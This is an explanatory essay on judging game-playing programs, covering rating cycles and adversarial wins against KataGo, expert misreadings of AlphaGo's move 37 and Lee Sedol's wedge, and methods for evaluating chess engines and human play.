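Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed Nash averaging, a method that copies cannot distort. Suppose two people each secretly choose a player from the pool, and the two players meet. Nash averaging finds the mixture of choices that no rival can beat on average, and scores every player against that mixture. In the earlier example, C and its copy share the weight that C had alone, and all the players tie. In Go, KataGo beats a professional, the professional beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so in a pool of these three, oddly, they all tie. This is reasonable if opponents can choose the best player to send against each rival, but it doesn't help predict an ordinary game.

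Cycles may matter more often at some levels of play than at others. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares games to a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the number of cycles among players at that strength. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards the tip, so a single rating should work best for very strong players. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper about a Chinese chess program, found this pattern in more than 10,000 online games, with the most cycles at middling ratings.

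Wang and colleagues see their results as evidence against relying on this picture for programs as strong as KataGo. The results and the picture can be partly reconciled, because the cycle in Go includes a novice-level adversary and so is not a cycle among equally strong players. A perfect player also could not be part of such a cycle, since nobody could beat it from a position that was not already lost. KataGo may be much further from perfect play than its lead over people suggests.

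Elo can also put players in the wrong order when there is no cycle, as Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) proved for some simple games in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. For example, suppose A scores 55% against both B and C, while B scores 95% against C. A has the better score against each opponent, but B scores more overall, so Elo puts B about 77 points above A. Bertrand and colleagues devised another ranking method that handles such games correctly, and it predicted real results better than Elo did.

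Wang and colleagues themselves had trouble with long chains of ratings when they estimated the Go strength of a copy of AlphaZero. Chains through two versions of the program Pachi gave human-scale ratings of 3813 and 3419, and a chain through GNU Go gave 3174. These estimates range from nearly the best player in the world to about the 300th best. Some of the spread comes from uncertainty about the reference programs' own ranks, so the spread doesn't measure only how far rating gaps fail to add up.

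### Average and worst-case strength

KataGo's rating is still useful despite its defeats. Large rings are very rare in normal games, and when a professional plays normally, the rating still predicts the right winner. Wang and colleagues relied on this when they estimated that KataGo with 512 visits would be rated more than 600 points above the best human. They got that figure by chaining ratings together and assuming that cycles did not matter.

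A rating averages a player's results over a pool of opponents, whereas worst-case strength is how the player does against the opponent best able to beat it. The two can be almost unrelated. When researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the repaired version scored 45.6% against the original without search, which made it slightly weaker by rating, by about 31 rating points. But against the adversary that exploited passing, the original lost 99.9% of its games and the repaired version lost none.

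Tests of worst-case strength can only show the minimum extent of a program's vulnerability. An adversary's failure proves little, because another adversary might succeed. In May 2023, KataGo seemed safe from the original adversary, but it began losing again after that adversary was trained further.

Rings are rare because players have had no reason to build them. But anybody can download KataGo or study the published games, so a player who wants to win can build a ring deliberately. Past games are a poor guide to how often rings will appear against such a player.

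### Could the same thing happen in chess?

A comparable case in chess would be a program that wins most of its games against Stockfish or Lc0 but loses to club players. The upsets described so far are much milder. Crafty's occasional draws with the best engines give it a score of only about 5%, and Crafty is a strong player by human standards. The Chinese chess results show cycles among human players of similar strength.

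Wang and colleagues did not test other games. Among chess engines, Lc0 seems a more natural target than Stockfish because, like KataGo, it learned by self-play and examines relatively few positions. It could have a similar weakness in positions that rarely arose in its training. Stockfish examines far more positions, which should expose short traps, but KataGo could still fail after a billion visits, so search alone may not be enough. The possibility of a draw should also protect a chess engine, because an attacker must do more than hold the position to win.

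Board size may matter too. Against KataGo with 8,192 visits, the ring attack won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, and a chessboard is 8 by 8. But that limit applies to the ring attack, and a weakness in a chess engine would take some other form. To find out whether one exists, researchers would have to train an adversary against a frozen copy of Lc0 or Stockfish, then test the adversary against club players.

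## Why did expert commentators misjudge move 37 and other machine moves?

A rating does not measure the quality of single moves, so people who wanted to know how well AlphaGo was playing in March 2016 had to ask professional Go players. In the second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March, several of these professionals thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake. In the fourth game, three days later, many praised a move by Lee, but other professionals soon believed they could refute it.

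### The board after 36 moves

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. They number the lines inwards from the nearest edge. Territory is easiest to enclose near the edge, because the edge forms part of the boundary. The outer three lines hold 192 of the board's 361 points.

Lee, playing White, had just placed a stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, to stake out that side. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (Regan, 2016), Michael Redmond, the professional commentating for DeepMind's English broadcast, thought P7 was a more normal reply. It would have supported the black stones in the lower right. AlphaGo instead played P10, on the fifth line, diagonally next to Lee's stone on the side facing the centre.

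Players call this a shoulder hit. The attacker presses the opponent's stone towards the edge. The opponent usually extends along the edge and takes territory there, while the attacker builds a wall facing the centre.

For each row of that wall, the defender gets about two points of territory if the stone is on the third line, the usual target, and three if it is on the fourth. Players conventionally thought three points a row was too much to give away for influence in the centre, where territory is harder to enclose. Regan himself first saw move 37 as a beginner's move that let White firm up the whole right side by answering at Q10.

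The convention had exceptions. In the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, Robert Jasiek pointed out that the Japanese professional Takemiya had pressed opponents down from as high as the sixth line when building a huge centre. Takemiya had also played the same kind of move as AlphaGo in the corners, placing a stone on the fifth line diagonally next to an opponent's stone on the fourth. Jasiek thought Takemiya would have approved of AlphaGo's move.

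### What the commentators said

Greg Kohs's documentary *AlphaGo* (2017) preserves much of the commentary. Lee had gone out to smoke when Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones, played move 37. Redmond copied the move onto the demonstration board, then moved the stone to another point because he suspected a transmission error. He called the move very surprising, and his co-host, Chris Garlock, said, "I thought it was a mistake."

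The commentators then explained that move 37 was odd because players don't normally make a shoulder hit on the fifth line. One called it an original move, the kind people play Go for. Redmond said he didn't really know yet whether it was good or bad.

Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten the previous October, was also watching. In the film, he describes his first reaction as a big shock. He says humans would never play the move because "it's just bad", though he could not say why. The longer he looked, the more he wondered whether a move that was bad for people might be fine for AlphaGo. He came to admire how the stone connected all the earlier black stones into a network. The film cuts between several broadcasts and what seem to be later interviews, so it doesn't show how quickly he changed his mind.

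Other professionals may have been harsher. A contributor to emeraldemon's thread had seen comments saying that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves and rated it well below top level. The contributor asked whether the move was the shoulder hit, and another assumed it was, but neither had watched the Chinese broadcast.

Redmond's doubts did not last. He praised AlphaGo's "beautiful, innovative game" on the day it was played, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Google AI computer takes second game from human champion* (2016). The next day he told the American Go E-Journal that the shoulder hit had really surprised him and had probably surprised Lee too.

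Accounts of Lee's reaction conflict. The Korea Herald, as cited by Spokane Public Radio, reported that the move made Lee leave his seat, perhaps to compose himself. In the film, Lee is already outside when Huang plays the move, and the commentators wait to see his face when he returns. The film's version is more convincing because it includes the commentators mentioning his absence before Huang plays the move.

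Fan says Lee then thought for more than 12 minutes about a reply that would normally take one or two. Regan says Lee used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes. Both could be right if Regan included the time that ran off the clock while Lee was away. In a statement published by Google DeepMind, Lee said he had regarded AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move convinced him it was creative.

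### One chance in ten thousand

After the game, one of AlphaGo's programmers found that the program had given move 37 a one in 10,000 probability of being played by a strong human. The figure came from AlphaGo's policy network, which Silver and colleagues had trained to predict strong players' moves using 30 million positions from the Go server KGS. People often cite it as a measure of how extraordinary the move was, but it did not estimate whether the move would help Black win.

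The network estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a strong player would choose P10. The board had about 325 empty points, so someone choosing at random would have played there about 30 times as often. But the network would also give tiny probabilities to terrible moves. Nobody can check the estimate by counting, either, because that would take tens of thousands of strong players facing the same position.

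AlphaGo could still choose the move because the human forecast only guided the start of its search. For each candidate, the search added a bonus to the estimated value of the move. The bonus was proportional to

predicted human probability / (1 + number of times already tried)

If two moves look equally valuable, but the network gives one a probability of 10% and the other one in 10,000, the search tries the first about 1,000 times before it tries the second. After that, the unlikely move can get a larger share of the search only by leading to good positions. Redmond's description of P10 as on the edge of AlphaGo's search fits this well. But he also called the figure the "possibility of playing that move" without saying who would play it, which makes it easy to mistake for AlphaGo's own chance of playing the move.

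### KataGo's analysis

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (December 2019) analyzed the game with KataGo, a later program, and reported that KataGo would have made one other exchange and then played the same shoulder hit as AlphaGo.

In the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37*, David Wu, KataGo's main developer, wrote that modern programs' evaluation of the position hardly changes over move 37 and the two or three moves that follow. He added that Lee's reply was fine and that both players had other options that were about equally good. Another contributor called move 37 very good but not optimal, and Lee's reply the best available.

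Wu also reported that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, so a modern network can find it without deep calculation. This figure isn't comparable with AlphaGo's one in 10,000, because AlphaGo's network predicted human moves. KataGo's network has learned from self-play which moves its own search is likely to favour, so the 25% doesn't measure how many people would play the move today.

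A small rise or no change in a program's evaluation doesn't show whether move 37 was great or ordinary. The evaluation already assumes that the player will find a good continuation, so even a brilliant move should leave it about where it was. The move's quality depends on how much worse the alternatives would have been, and according to Wu, some of them were hardly worse.

This evidence is good enough to reject the first verdict on the broadcast, but it is not very detailed. Neither AI Sensei nor Wu gave the estimated winning chances for each candidate move or the amount of search behind them. Both relied on KataGo, so their opinions are not independent. The disagreement about whether Black should have made another exchange first is small enough to matter only to a professional.

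### Did move 37 win the game?

It is easier to show that move 37 was surprising and sound than to show that it decided the game. DeepMind's founder, Hassabis (2026), repeated the claim that it did for the match's tenth anniversary. *From games to biology and beyond* calls the move "decisive" and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. A Google Arts & Culture page about the film also calls it the critical move that helped AlphaGo to win. Neither supports the claim with an analysis of the game.

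Move 37 turned out to be useful. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, described how it worked together with two earlier black moves, 15 and 29. Move 15 was a small threat that professionals usually save for much later. Black ended up with ten points of territory in that area. Regan noted that Lee did not get the solid right side that White should have gained according to the textbook objection. Lee felt obliged to defend further north at P11, and in the closing phase Black pushed him back two lines from where his wall could have stood.

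But Regan also wrote that move 37 "did not win the game", citing an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. Redmond thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game, when a few slack moves allowed AlphaGo to build an advantage almost unnoticed. If Wu is right that the evaluation barely changed around move 37, other moves must have decided the game.

The human accounts of the rest of the game conflict, though. Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead. Kim Myungwan, a professional commentating for the American Go Association, thought late in the game that Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps in not starting a particular fight at the top. According to another American Go E-Journal report, Hassabis said AlphaGo had been confident from about the midpoint, while the professional commentators still couldn't tell who was leading. Lee's account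 contradicts the commentary that had him ahead for several stretches, and Kim's is hard to reconcile with the slack moves that Redmond saw. The claim that Lee was ahead after move 37 is therefore hardly better supported than the claim that the move had beaten him.

The move may have hurt Lee by using up his time. He spent about a sixth of his remaining time on his reply. In the last quarter of the game he had only a minute for each move, and he seemed to Regan to stumble for lack of time. He resigned after move 211. No one can say whether another 10 or 15 minutes would have saved him, and any other baffling move would also have taken time to answer.

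### Lee's wedge in the fourth game

Lee had lost the first three games and was behind again in the fourth, on 13 March. AlphaGo, playing Black, had a large framework in the centre, and Lee needed to rescue the white stones inside it. With move 78 he played a wedge at L11, placing a stone directly between two black stones. AlphaGo answered at K10, Lee's stones broke out, and Black's position collapsed. Gu Li reportedly called the wedge a divine move. An Younggil, another professional, called it brilliant and thought it had provoked a strange miscalculation.

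Within hours, contributors to apetresc's thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016) asked what would have happened if Black had answered at L10, one point to the right. During the live broadcast, Kim had found no continuation that worked for White after that reply. Zhang Dongyue, a Chinese professional, looked for one after the game and didn't find one either. An then published what he considered Black's strongest line, and Cho Hyeyeon, a fourth professional, agreed that the wedge did not work.

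The praise and the refutation may come from people who had looked at different variations. A contributor checked the recorded commentaries of Gu Li and Ke Jie, and neither had covered L10. An admitted that he had not seen it during the game. L10 was a fairly obvious candidate because it threatens to capture the wedging stone, and one amateur said a move like it had been his first instinct.

Even if L10 stops White from breaking out, Lee's position might not have been lost. In a variation one contributor passed on, White settles for reducing Black's territory at the top by about ten points and gaining about fifteen on the right, leaving a difficult but close game. Professionals worked out the main variations by hand within two days of the game, and the thread contains no analysis by a stronger program. According to an article that O'Reilly reproduces, Aja Huang later said that a repaired AlphaGo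 answered the wedge correctly and kept Black's advantage, but that is DeepMind's judgement of its own program.

Lee said at the press conference that he had searched for other moves and found none, and was puzzled by the praise. The contributor who had called the wedge "a divine and the strongest bluff" withdrew the word "bluff" six minutes later. A bluff is a bad move that relies on the opponent's error, whereas the wedge was probably the best move in a position where no move worked against perfect replies.

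*Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* also quotes a message Hassabis posted during the game, saying that AlphaGo's mistake came at move 79 but that the program detected it only around move 87. Its estimate of its winning chances therefore stayed high for about eight moves after the error. Another contributor reported Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing the wedge below one in 10,000. This contributor suspected that AlphaGo had searched few continuations of the wedge beforehand and then took only its usual minute to answer. Another replied that more thinking time would probably not have helped, because the estimate took so many moves to drop.

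### Why a winning program plays slack moves

Commentators also misjudged moves that gave away points. People usually measure a lead by counting territory, and a larger lead leaves more room for later mistakes. AlphaGo chose moves by its estimated chance of winning and ignored the margin. Suppose one move wins by 20 points in 90% of continuations and loses in the rest, while another wins by half a point in 95%. AlphaGo would choose the second, although it appears to throw away almost 20 points.

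The film shows a member of DeepMind's team explaining this to viewers during the second game. A slow-looking move might be a sign that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances was high. Kierulf gave an example from late in the same game, when Lee threatened AlphaGo's territory at the top with move 166. AlphaGo let him go ahead and secured points in the centre instead.

Some commentators had already misjudged AlphaGo's play in the first game. In the film, they are excited to spot what they call a clear mistake by AlphaGo, perhaps its first. Later one of them counts the territory and cannot believe that AlphaGo, playing White, is well ahead. They had recognised that the move lost points but hadn't noticed that AlphaGo was far enough ahead to lose them and still win.

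The explanation is easy to overuse, because it can excuse almost any bad move by the winner. Moves 58 and 59 of the fifth game show the problem. Live commentators had found a strong continuation for AlphaGo, which was playing White, but it chose a different exchange and its group on the left died. In his commentary on *Game 5*, Fan Hui calls the choice foolish from the point of view of a human looking for the best move. But he checked AlphaGo's records and found that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed.

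The dead stones also had some value, because they made an attack at the bottom work that would have failed before. By move 68 White had sealed Black into the corner there and had an estimated winning chance above 70%. Fan thought AlphaGo might have missed an opportunity to settle the game at once but was by no means behind.

Hassabis was harsher just after the game. In a message quoted in Fortune's *Google AI DeepMind wins final Go match* (2016), he marvelled at AlphaGo's comeback from its "initial big mistake" against Lee. He did not identify the mistake, but it was presumably this exchange.

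AlphaGo's steady estimate of its winning chances cannot settle the disagreement, because the estimate had also stayed high for several moves after a real blunder in the fourth game. A program that misjudges a position will usually misjudge its winning chances there too, so a steady estimate shows only that the program detected no problem. The attack at the bottom is better evidence because people could check it move by move. It shows that AlphaGo got something in return for the stones it gave up, but not that giving them up was the best choice.

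The same method of choosing moves produces a different kind of strange move when the program is behind. After move 87 of the fourth game, AlphaGo played several moves that commentators could not understand. The physicist Mile Gu, quoted by 9to5Google, suggested that when every reasonable move has a low chance of winning, the program plays moves that would turn the game around unless the opponent finds the one correct reply. A strong human opponent finds it at once, which leaves the program in a worse position. People who are behind tend to keep the game close and wait for an error, but AlphaGo did not take the margin into account when it was losing either.

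### Deep Blue's 44th move

In a famous chess case, an expert supposedly made the opposite error and took a meaningless move for a deep one. Near the end of the first game of its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, Deep Blue was losing and moved a rook to a square where it did no good. *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), by the statistician Nate Silver, attributes the move to a bug. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, told Silver that the program had failed to choose a move and had fallen back on a random one. Kasparov and his assistant looked for a reason after the game and reportedly concluded that Deep Blue must have calculated that the more natural move would lose by force some twenty moves later.

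Some parts of this story are better supported than others. Campbell was in a position to know about the bug, though he was speaking 15 years later. The account of what Kasparov believed comes from his own camp. The popular conclusion that the random move frightened him into losing the match is an inference. Kasparov won that first game, and the second gave him other reasons to be disturbed, including a quiet positional move that he found hard to believe a machine had chosen.

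A contributor to the discussion of move 37 mentions Kasparov's match against Deep Blue as a well-known example of a random move having a psychological effect, but cites no source. Regan's work on the quality of chess moves provides some indirect support, since he estimates that Kasparov played about 200 rating points below his usual form in the match. But six games are a small sample, and fatigue, the publicity or an unfamiliar opponent could also have weakened his play.

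### Convention, surprise and the result

Redmond moved the black stone to a different point before he had analysed anything. The move broke a rule built up over centuries of human games, and according to Wu, Redmond had little else to judge it by. The shoulder hit leads to no sharp fighting that a player can calculate to the end. The resulting shapes are easy to foresee, but it is hard to judge whether they will be worth having 50 or 100 moves later. Wu considers programs superhuman at this kind of judgement but weaker in sharp tactical positions, where professionals still occasionally calculate better.

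The wedge was a tactical move, so commentators could in principle have checked it on the spot. Those who called it brilliant while overlooking L10 miscalculated. Some amateurs then deferred to them. One had seen that Kim could find no way to make the wedge work, but hesitated because he didn't think Gu Li would have called it divine unless it worked against the best defence.

Whether a move is surprising is an even poorer guide to its quality than whether it is conventional. AlphaGo's network reportedly gave both the shoulder hit and the wedge a probability of about one in 10,000 or less. Commentators first suspected that the shoulder hit was a mistake and saw genius in the wedge, but the probabilities could not distinguish a mistake from a brilliant move. The player's reputation probably influenced the commentators. By the fourth game AlphaGo had won three times, and when it began to play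 badly after the wedge, a commentator in the film said only that he wasn't sure what it was trying to do. Three days earlier, before AlphaGo's second and third wins, the same sort of move might have been considered an obvious blunder.

People also judge a move differently once they know who won. After the second game, a contributor to emeraldemon's thread wrote that Gu Li and the others might have to reconsider their criticism of the shoulder hit. Nobody in the thread had refuted the criticism, but AlphaGo had won. The result also improved the reputation of Lee's wedge. If AlphaGo had answered at L10 and won, the wedge would probably have been remembered, if at all, as a desperate attempt in a lost game. Hassabis first wrote of AlphaGo's mistake and then, at the press conference, put more emphasis on Lee's brilliance, which one contributor took for good public relations.

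Players were also used to reading the person across the board, and Huang's behaviour could mislead them. In the first game, he smacked down a stone with evident excitement, although the move was not a good one. A contributor reported that several professionals had privately complained about his behaviour and would have preferred to face a robot arm.

To separate these influences, somebody would have to show professionals the positions without the players' names or the results and ask them to choose and explain a move. The broadcasts could not do that. The commentators were normally the strongest players present, so viewers had nobody who could correct them. The day after the second game, Regan asked who, apart from AlphaGo, could now check their opinions.

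## Who judges the moves now, and what can check the judge?

Commentators now usually check a move by looking at an engine's evaluation. Chess broadcasts and websites show this evaluation beside the board, so a beginner can see within seconds that a grandmaster has made a mistake, often without knowing why. Engines now judge moves as Redmond and his colleagues did in 2016, but there is no stronger player to correct the best engines' evaluations.

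### From pawns to winning chances

Chess engines traditionally gave their evaluations in pawns, so +1.00 meant an advantage worth one pawn. Programmers calculated the number from factors that players recognised. A knight or bishop typically counted for 3 to 3.5 pawns, a rook for about 5 and a queen for 8.5 to 10, with adjustments for factors such as mobility and king safety. Stockfish now uses a neural network instead, and version 16.1 removed the last of its handwritten evaluation. A network's output does not divide into such factors, so nobody can examine them separately to find out what is wrong with a move.

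The network also made Stockfish's evaluations correspond less closely to pawns. According to the developers' note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), Stockfish won half its games against itself from an evaluation of +1.13 in June 2020 and +1.67 in July 2022. From +1.40, it would therefore have won more than half its games in 2020 but fewer than half in 2022.

Since version 15.1, released in late 2022, Stockfish's developers have defined an evaluation of +1.00 as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. A calculation in the forum thread *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations* gives 49.7% wins, 50.3% draws and no losses at +1.00, or about 75% of the points.

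These percentages come from games that Stockfish plays against itself on Fishtest, with one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds per move. The developers use the results of those games as a substitute for the true result of each position, which is usually unknown. A contributor to *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output* pointed out that the percentages therefore depend on which games the developers choose. An update described in Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model* restricted the data to this time control and to versions of nearly equal strength. Fewer games end in draws when players have less time, and a player may win even from a position with a negative evaluation if the opponent is weak.

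The developers have to refit the evaluation scale as Stockfish changes. They divide an internal value by a constant to get the displayed evaluation. In January 2026 they raised the constant from 377 to 385, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026). On 1 September they cut it to 304, based on more than two million recent games that started from unbalanced openings. An old evaluation of +0.78 now appears as about +1.00, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). The update did not change Stockfish's moves.

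The same engine evaluation predicts different results for human players of different strengths. Regan used Stockfish 7 to evaluate positions from games between evenly matched players and compared the evaluations with the results. An advantage affected the results of players rated in the 2600s about 60% more strongly than those of players rated in the 1600s. If the stronger group scores 75% of the points with a given advantage, the weaker group should score only about 67% with it.

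Stockfish gives evaluations and a best move, but websites choose labels such as "blunder" and "brilliant move" and the rules for assigning them.

### Crafty's verdict on the world champions

An engine that can judge one move can also judge a career. In *Computers choose*, Guid and Bratko (2006) compared the fourteen world champions from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik, most of whom never met. They took more than 37,000 positions from title matches and searched each one 12 plies deep with a modified version of Crafty. For each position, they subtracted Crafty's evaluation of the champion's move from its evaluation of the move it rated best. A player's score was the average difference, so lower was better.

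José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first, but he tended to reach simple positions, in which all the champions made fewer mistakes. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would do in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first. Kramnik also had the best single match, losing an average of 0.09 pawns per move against Kasparov in 2000.

Crafty was weaker than many of the players it was judging. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that the study measured how closely the champions played like Crafty. By this method, Crafty would top any list, and much stronger engines might be ranked in reverse order of strength because they disagreed with it more often. Riis gave the example of a bishop move Kasparov played against Nigel Short in 2001. The move was crushing and perhaps the only way to win, but Crafty rated it more than two pawns worse than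 its own choice and did not rank it among its 20 best moves.

Guid and Bratko replied that a weak judge can still rank players correctly. Suppose that every position has one best move and n inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability p, and the judge finds it with probability q. They agree if both find the best move or both make the same mistake:

chance of agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / n

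If each position has one best move and ten inferior ones, and the judge finds the best move 70% of the time, players who find it in 90%, 80% and 70% of positions will agree with the judge in 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9% of them. The judge underrates all three players but ranks them correctly. Any judge that found the best move more than one time in eleven, the rate expected from random guessing, would also rank them correctly.

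The formula assumes that the player and the judge make their mistakes independently, and Riis's objection was really about this assumption. Suppose the 70% player errs in exactly the same positions as the judge and chooses the same wrong move in half of them. The two then agree in 85% of positions, so the weakest of the three players ranks first.

Checking whether Crafty favoured Capablanca in this way required other engines. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) first varied the depth of Crafty's search and concluded that players with clearly different scores would probably keep their order. Guid and Bratko then used three stronger programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*. All three ranked Capablanca above Max Euwe, and Euwe above Steinitz, at every depth tested. The order of players with closer scores was less stable.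 Crafty ranked Anatoly Karpov above Kasparov, Rybka 3 reversed that order, and Bobby Fischer did much better with Rybka 3 than with Crafty.

These results make it unlikely that Capablanca came first because of a peculiarity of Crafty. They cannot rule out a preference shared by all four programs, such as one for quiet positions. Evaluations of individual positions also varied a lot between programs. For one position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca, ten programs searching 12 plies gave evaluations from −0.35 to +0.20, and two consecutive versions of Shredder differed by 0.35.

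Riis had a deeper objection that a stronger engine would not remove. In a position that is a draw with best play, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against a perfect opponent, but the best move against a fallible one is the move most likely to cause a mistake. Which move that is depends on the opponent.

### Regan's ratings from moves alone

Regan turned this kind of analysis into a rating on the human scale. He points out in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012) that a professional may play only 50 games in a year, but those games contain some 1,500 important decisions. A rating based on moves can therefore draw on much more data than one based on results.

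The judge was Rybka 3, searching to a reported depth of 13, and it evaluated all the reasonable moves in each position. Regan left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. The model then estimates the probability that a player chooses each move. If the best move has probability p₀, the probability of another move is

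p = p₀^a, where a = e^((δ/s)^c)

Here δ is the difference between the two evaluations, scaled so that it counts for less when one side is already well ahead. The other two numbers describe the player. A small s means that the player notices small differences, and a large c means that the player rarely makes very bad moves. (The *Compendium* prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would make worse moves more likely than better ones.)

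Suppose a player has only two legal moves, evaluated at 0.00 and −0.65. With the values of s and c that Regan found for each rating, the model predicts that a player rated 2500 chooses the better move 83% of the time and a player rated 1600 chooses it 76% of the time.

To rate somebody, Regan finds the s and c that best fit the person's moves, then calculates the average error that such a player would make on a fixed set of positions from championship games. A straight line fitted to players with known ratings converts the error into an Intrinsic Performance Rating, or IPR:

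IPR = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

The method works well for large groups of strong players. Regan analysed about 52,000 moves from elite tournaments. The players' average rating was 2760, and their combined IPR was 2742. For single tournaments, the IPR ranged from 154 points below the players' average rating to 115 above it. The method can also rate players who died before Elo ratings existed. Capablanca's games at New York in 1927 had an IPR of 2936, and 59 of the most important games of Paul Morphy, the leading player of the late 1850s, had an IPR of 2344.

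The *Compendium* says that the judge should search deeply enough to be stronger than the player. Regan later applied the method to computers, some of which were about as strong as Rybka 3 or stronger.

| Year | Program | Opposition | IPR | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 3055 | ±140 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 3160 | ±115 |
| 2013 | Junior | computer championship | 2995 | ±120 |
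| 2015 | Jonny | computer championship | 2970 | ±110 |

Engines improved greatly between 2002 and 2015, but these figures show no progress, partly because of the formula. A player who always chose Rybka 3's moves would be rated 3571, and each different move lowers the rating, even if it is better than Rybka's. Regan warned that the IPR measures similarity to Rybka 3 and probably stops distinguishing between players somewhere below 3100. The IPR also measures accuracy more than the problems a player sets for the opponent. The small samples and different opponents make the table hard to read in detail, and it does not show that Jonny was weaker than the Deep Fritz of 2002.

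Regan was already preparing a version with Komodo and Stockfish as judges. With a stronger judge, the method works up to a higher level of play, but it still cannot rate the strongest engine of the day.

### Endings with a proven result

In endings with up to seven pieces, tablebases show whether any engine's move is right or wrong, however strange it looks. Programs compute tablebases by working backwards from finished games. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the correct line in such endings is sometimes highly artificial, with counter-intuitive moves.

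*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero. The test covered nine types of three- and four-piece endings and included every position where the player to move could win or draw but also had a move that would spoil that result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win.

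They compared an early network with the best one available in May 2021. Each network chose moves first without search and then with 400 simulations, a very small search for a modern engine. Their counts give these error rates for the roughly 20.6 million four-piece positions.

| Network | Without search | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

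With search, the strong network made 714 mistakes, about one in 29,000 positions. It did worst when each side had a king and a pawn, with one mistake in about 11,000 positions. It made no mistakes with three pieces on the board or when each side had a king and a rook.

Some mistakes remained after a much longer search. In one position, two king moves won, but the program chose a third that only drew. Its network overvalued the drawing move, and the program needed about 12,000 simulations to switch to another move.

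Haque and colleagues found that the network alone made more mistakes in groups of positions that contained few examples. With queen against rook, only 3.4% of the positions were draws, and the network made mistakes in about 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the wins. This is probably because few such positions appeared in its training. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones may have the same cause.

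The test gave every position equal weight, however unlikely it was to arise in a game, so the error rates don't show how often Leela would spoil a real ending. They also can't be extended to the middlegame, which has no tablebase and far more chances for error. Tablebases don't resolve Riis's objection about drawn positions, because they give all drawing moves the same value.

A forced checkmate is also a proof, because anybody can check it by playing out every defence. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela failed to find one after examining 60 million positions. Leela gave its preferred move a 5.9% chance of winning and the knight check that starts the mating sequence 4.9%. It had spent 92.5% of its search on a different capture. The mate requires the side already behind in material to sacrifice a bishop, and the benefit appears only at the end. Stockfish discards more than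 90% of the possible moves to search the rest more deeply, so it can miss a short mate when the mating move is among those discarded.

### One position, two evaluations

Most positions have no proven value to check an engine's evaluation against, but its evaluations can still be checked against each other. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for pairs of positions that must have the same value. If an engine evaluates them very differently, at least one evaluation is wrong, although the test does not show which.

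They ran four checks on Leela:

- In a position without pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.
- Swapping the two sides' positions should leave the player to move with the same chances.
- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- Playing the move that the engine itself recommends should hardly change the evaluation either.

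Leela's evaluations ran from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 corresponded to a quarter of a point in the expected result. Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation.

| Check | Positions | Differences above 0.1 | Differences above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
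| Only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The first check used artificial positions in which each side had the same four pieces and no pawns, which is rare in real games. The other positions came from the middlegames of master games. Serious contradictions were rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is still about 180. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate fell to zero because White could now play for mate.

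More search reduced the number of failures, but slowly. Searching eight times as many positions per evaluation cut it by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also looked for failures with a genetic algorithm instead of random positions. The algorithm repeatedly altered the positions that had produced the largest contradictions, and it found up to nine times as many severe failures. A low failure rate on random positions is therefore a poor guide to what someone could find by looking for failures deliberately, as KataGo's developers had also learned. Stockfish also failed each of the four kinds of check at times, with both its neural network and its older handwritten evaluation.

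The checks are valuable because a club player can verify each failure without knowing the right evaluation of either position. But passing them would not prove that an engine evaluates positions well. An engine that gave every position exactly 0.00 would be consistent but useless. A contradiction also need not lead to a bad move, because an engine can evaluate a position wrongly and still pick the best continuation.

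### Can people learn to judge these moves?

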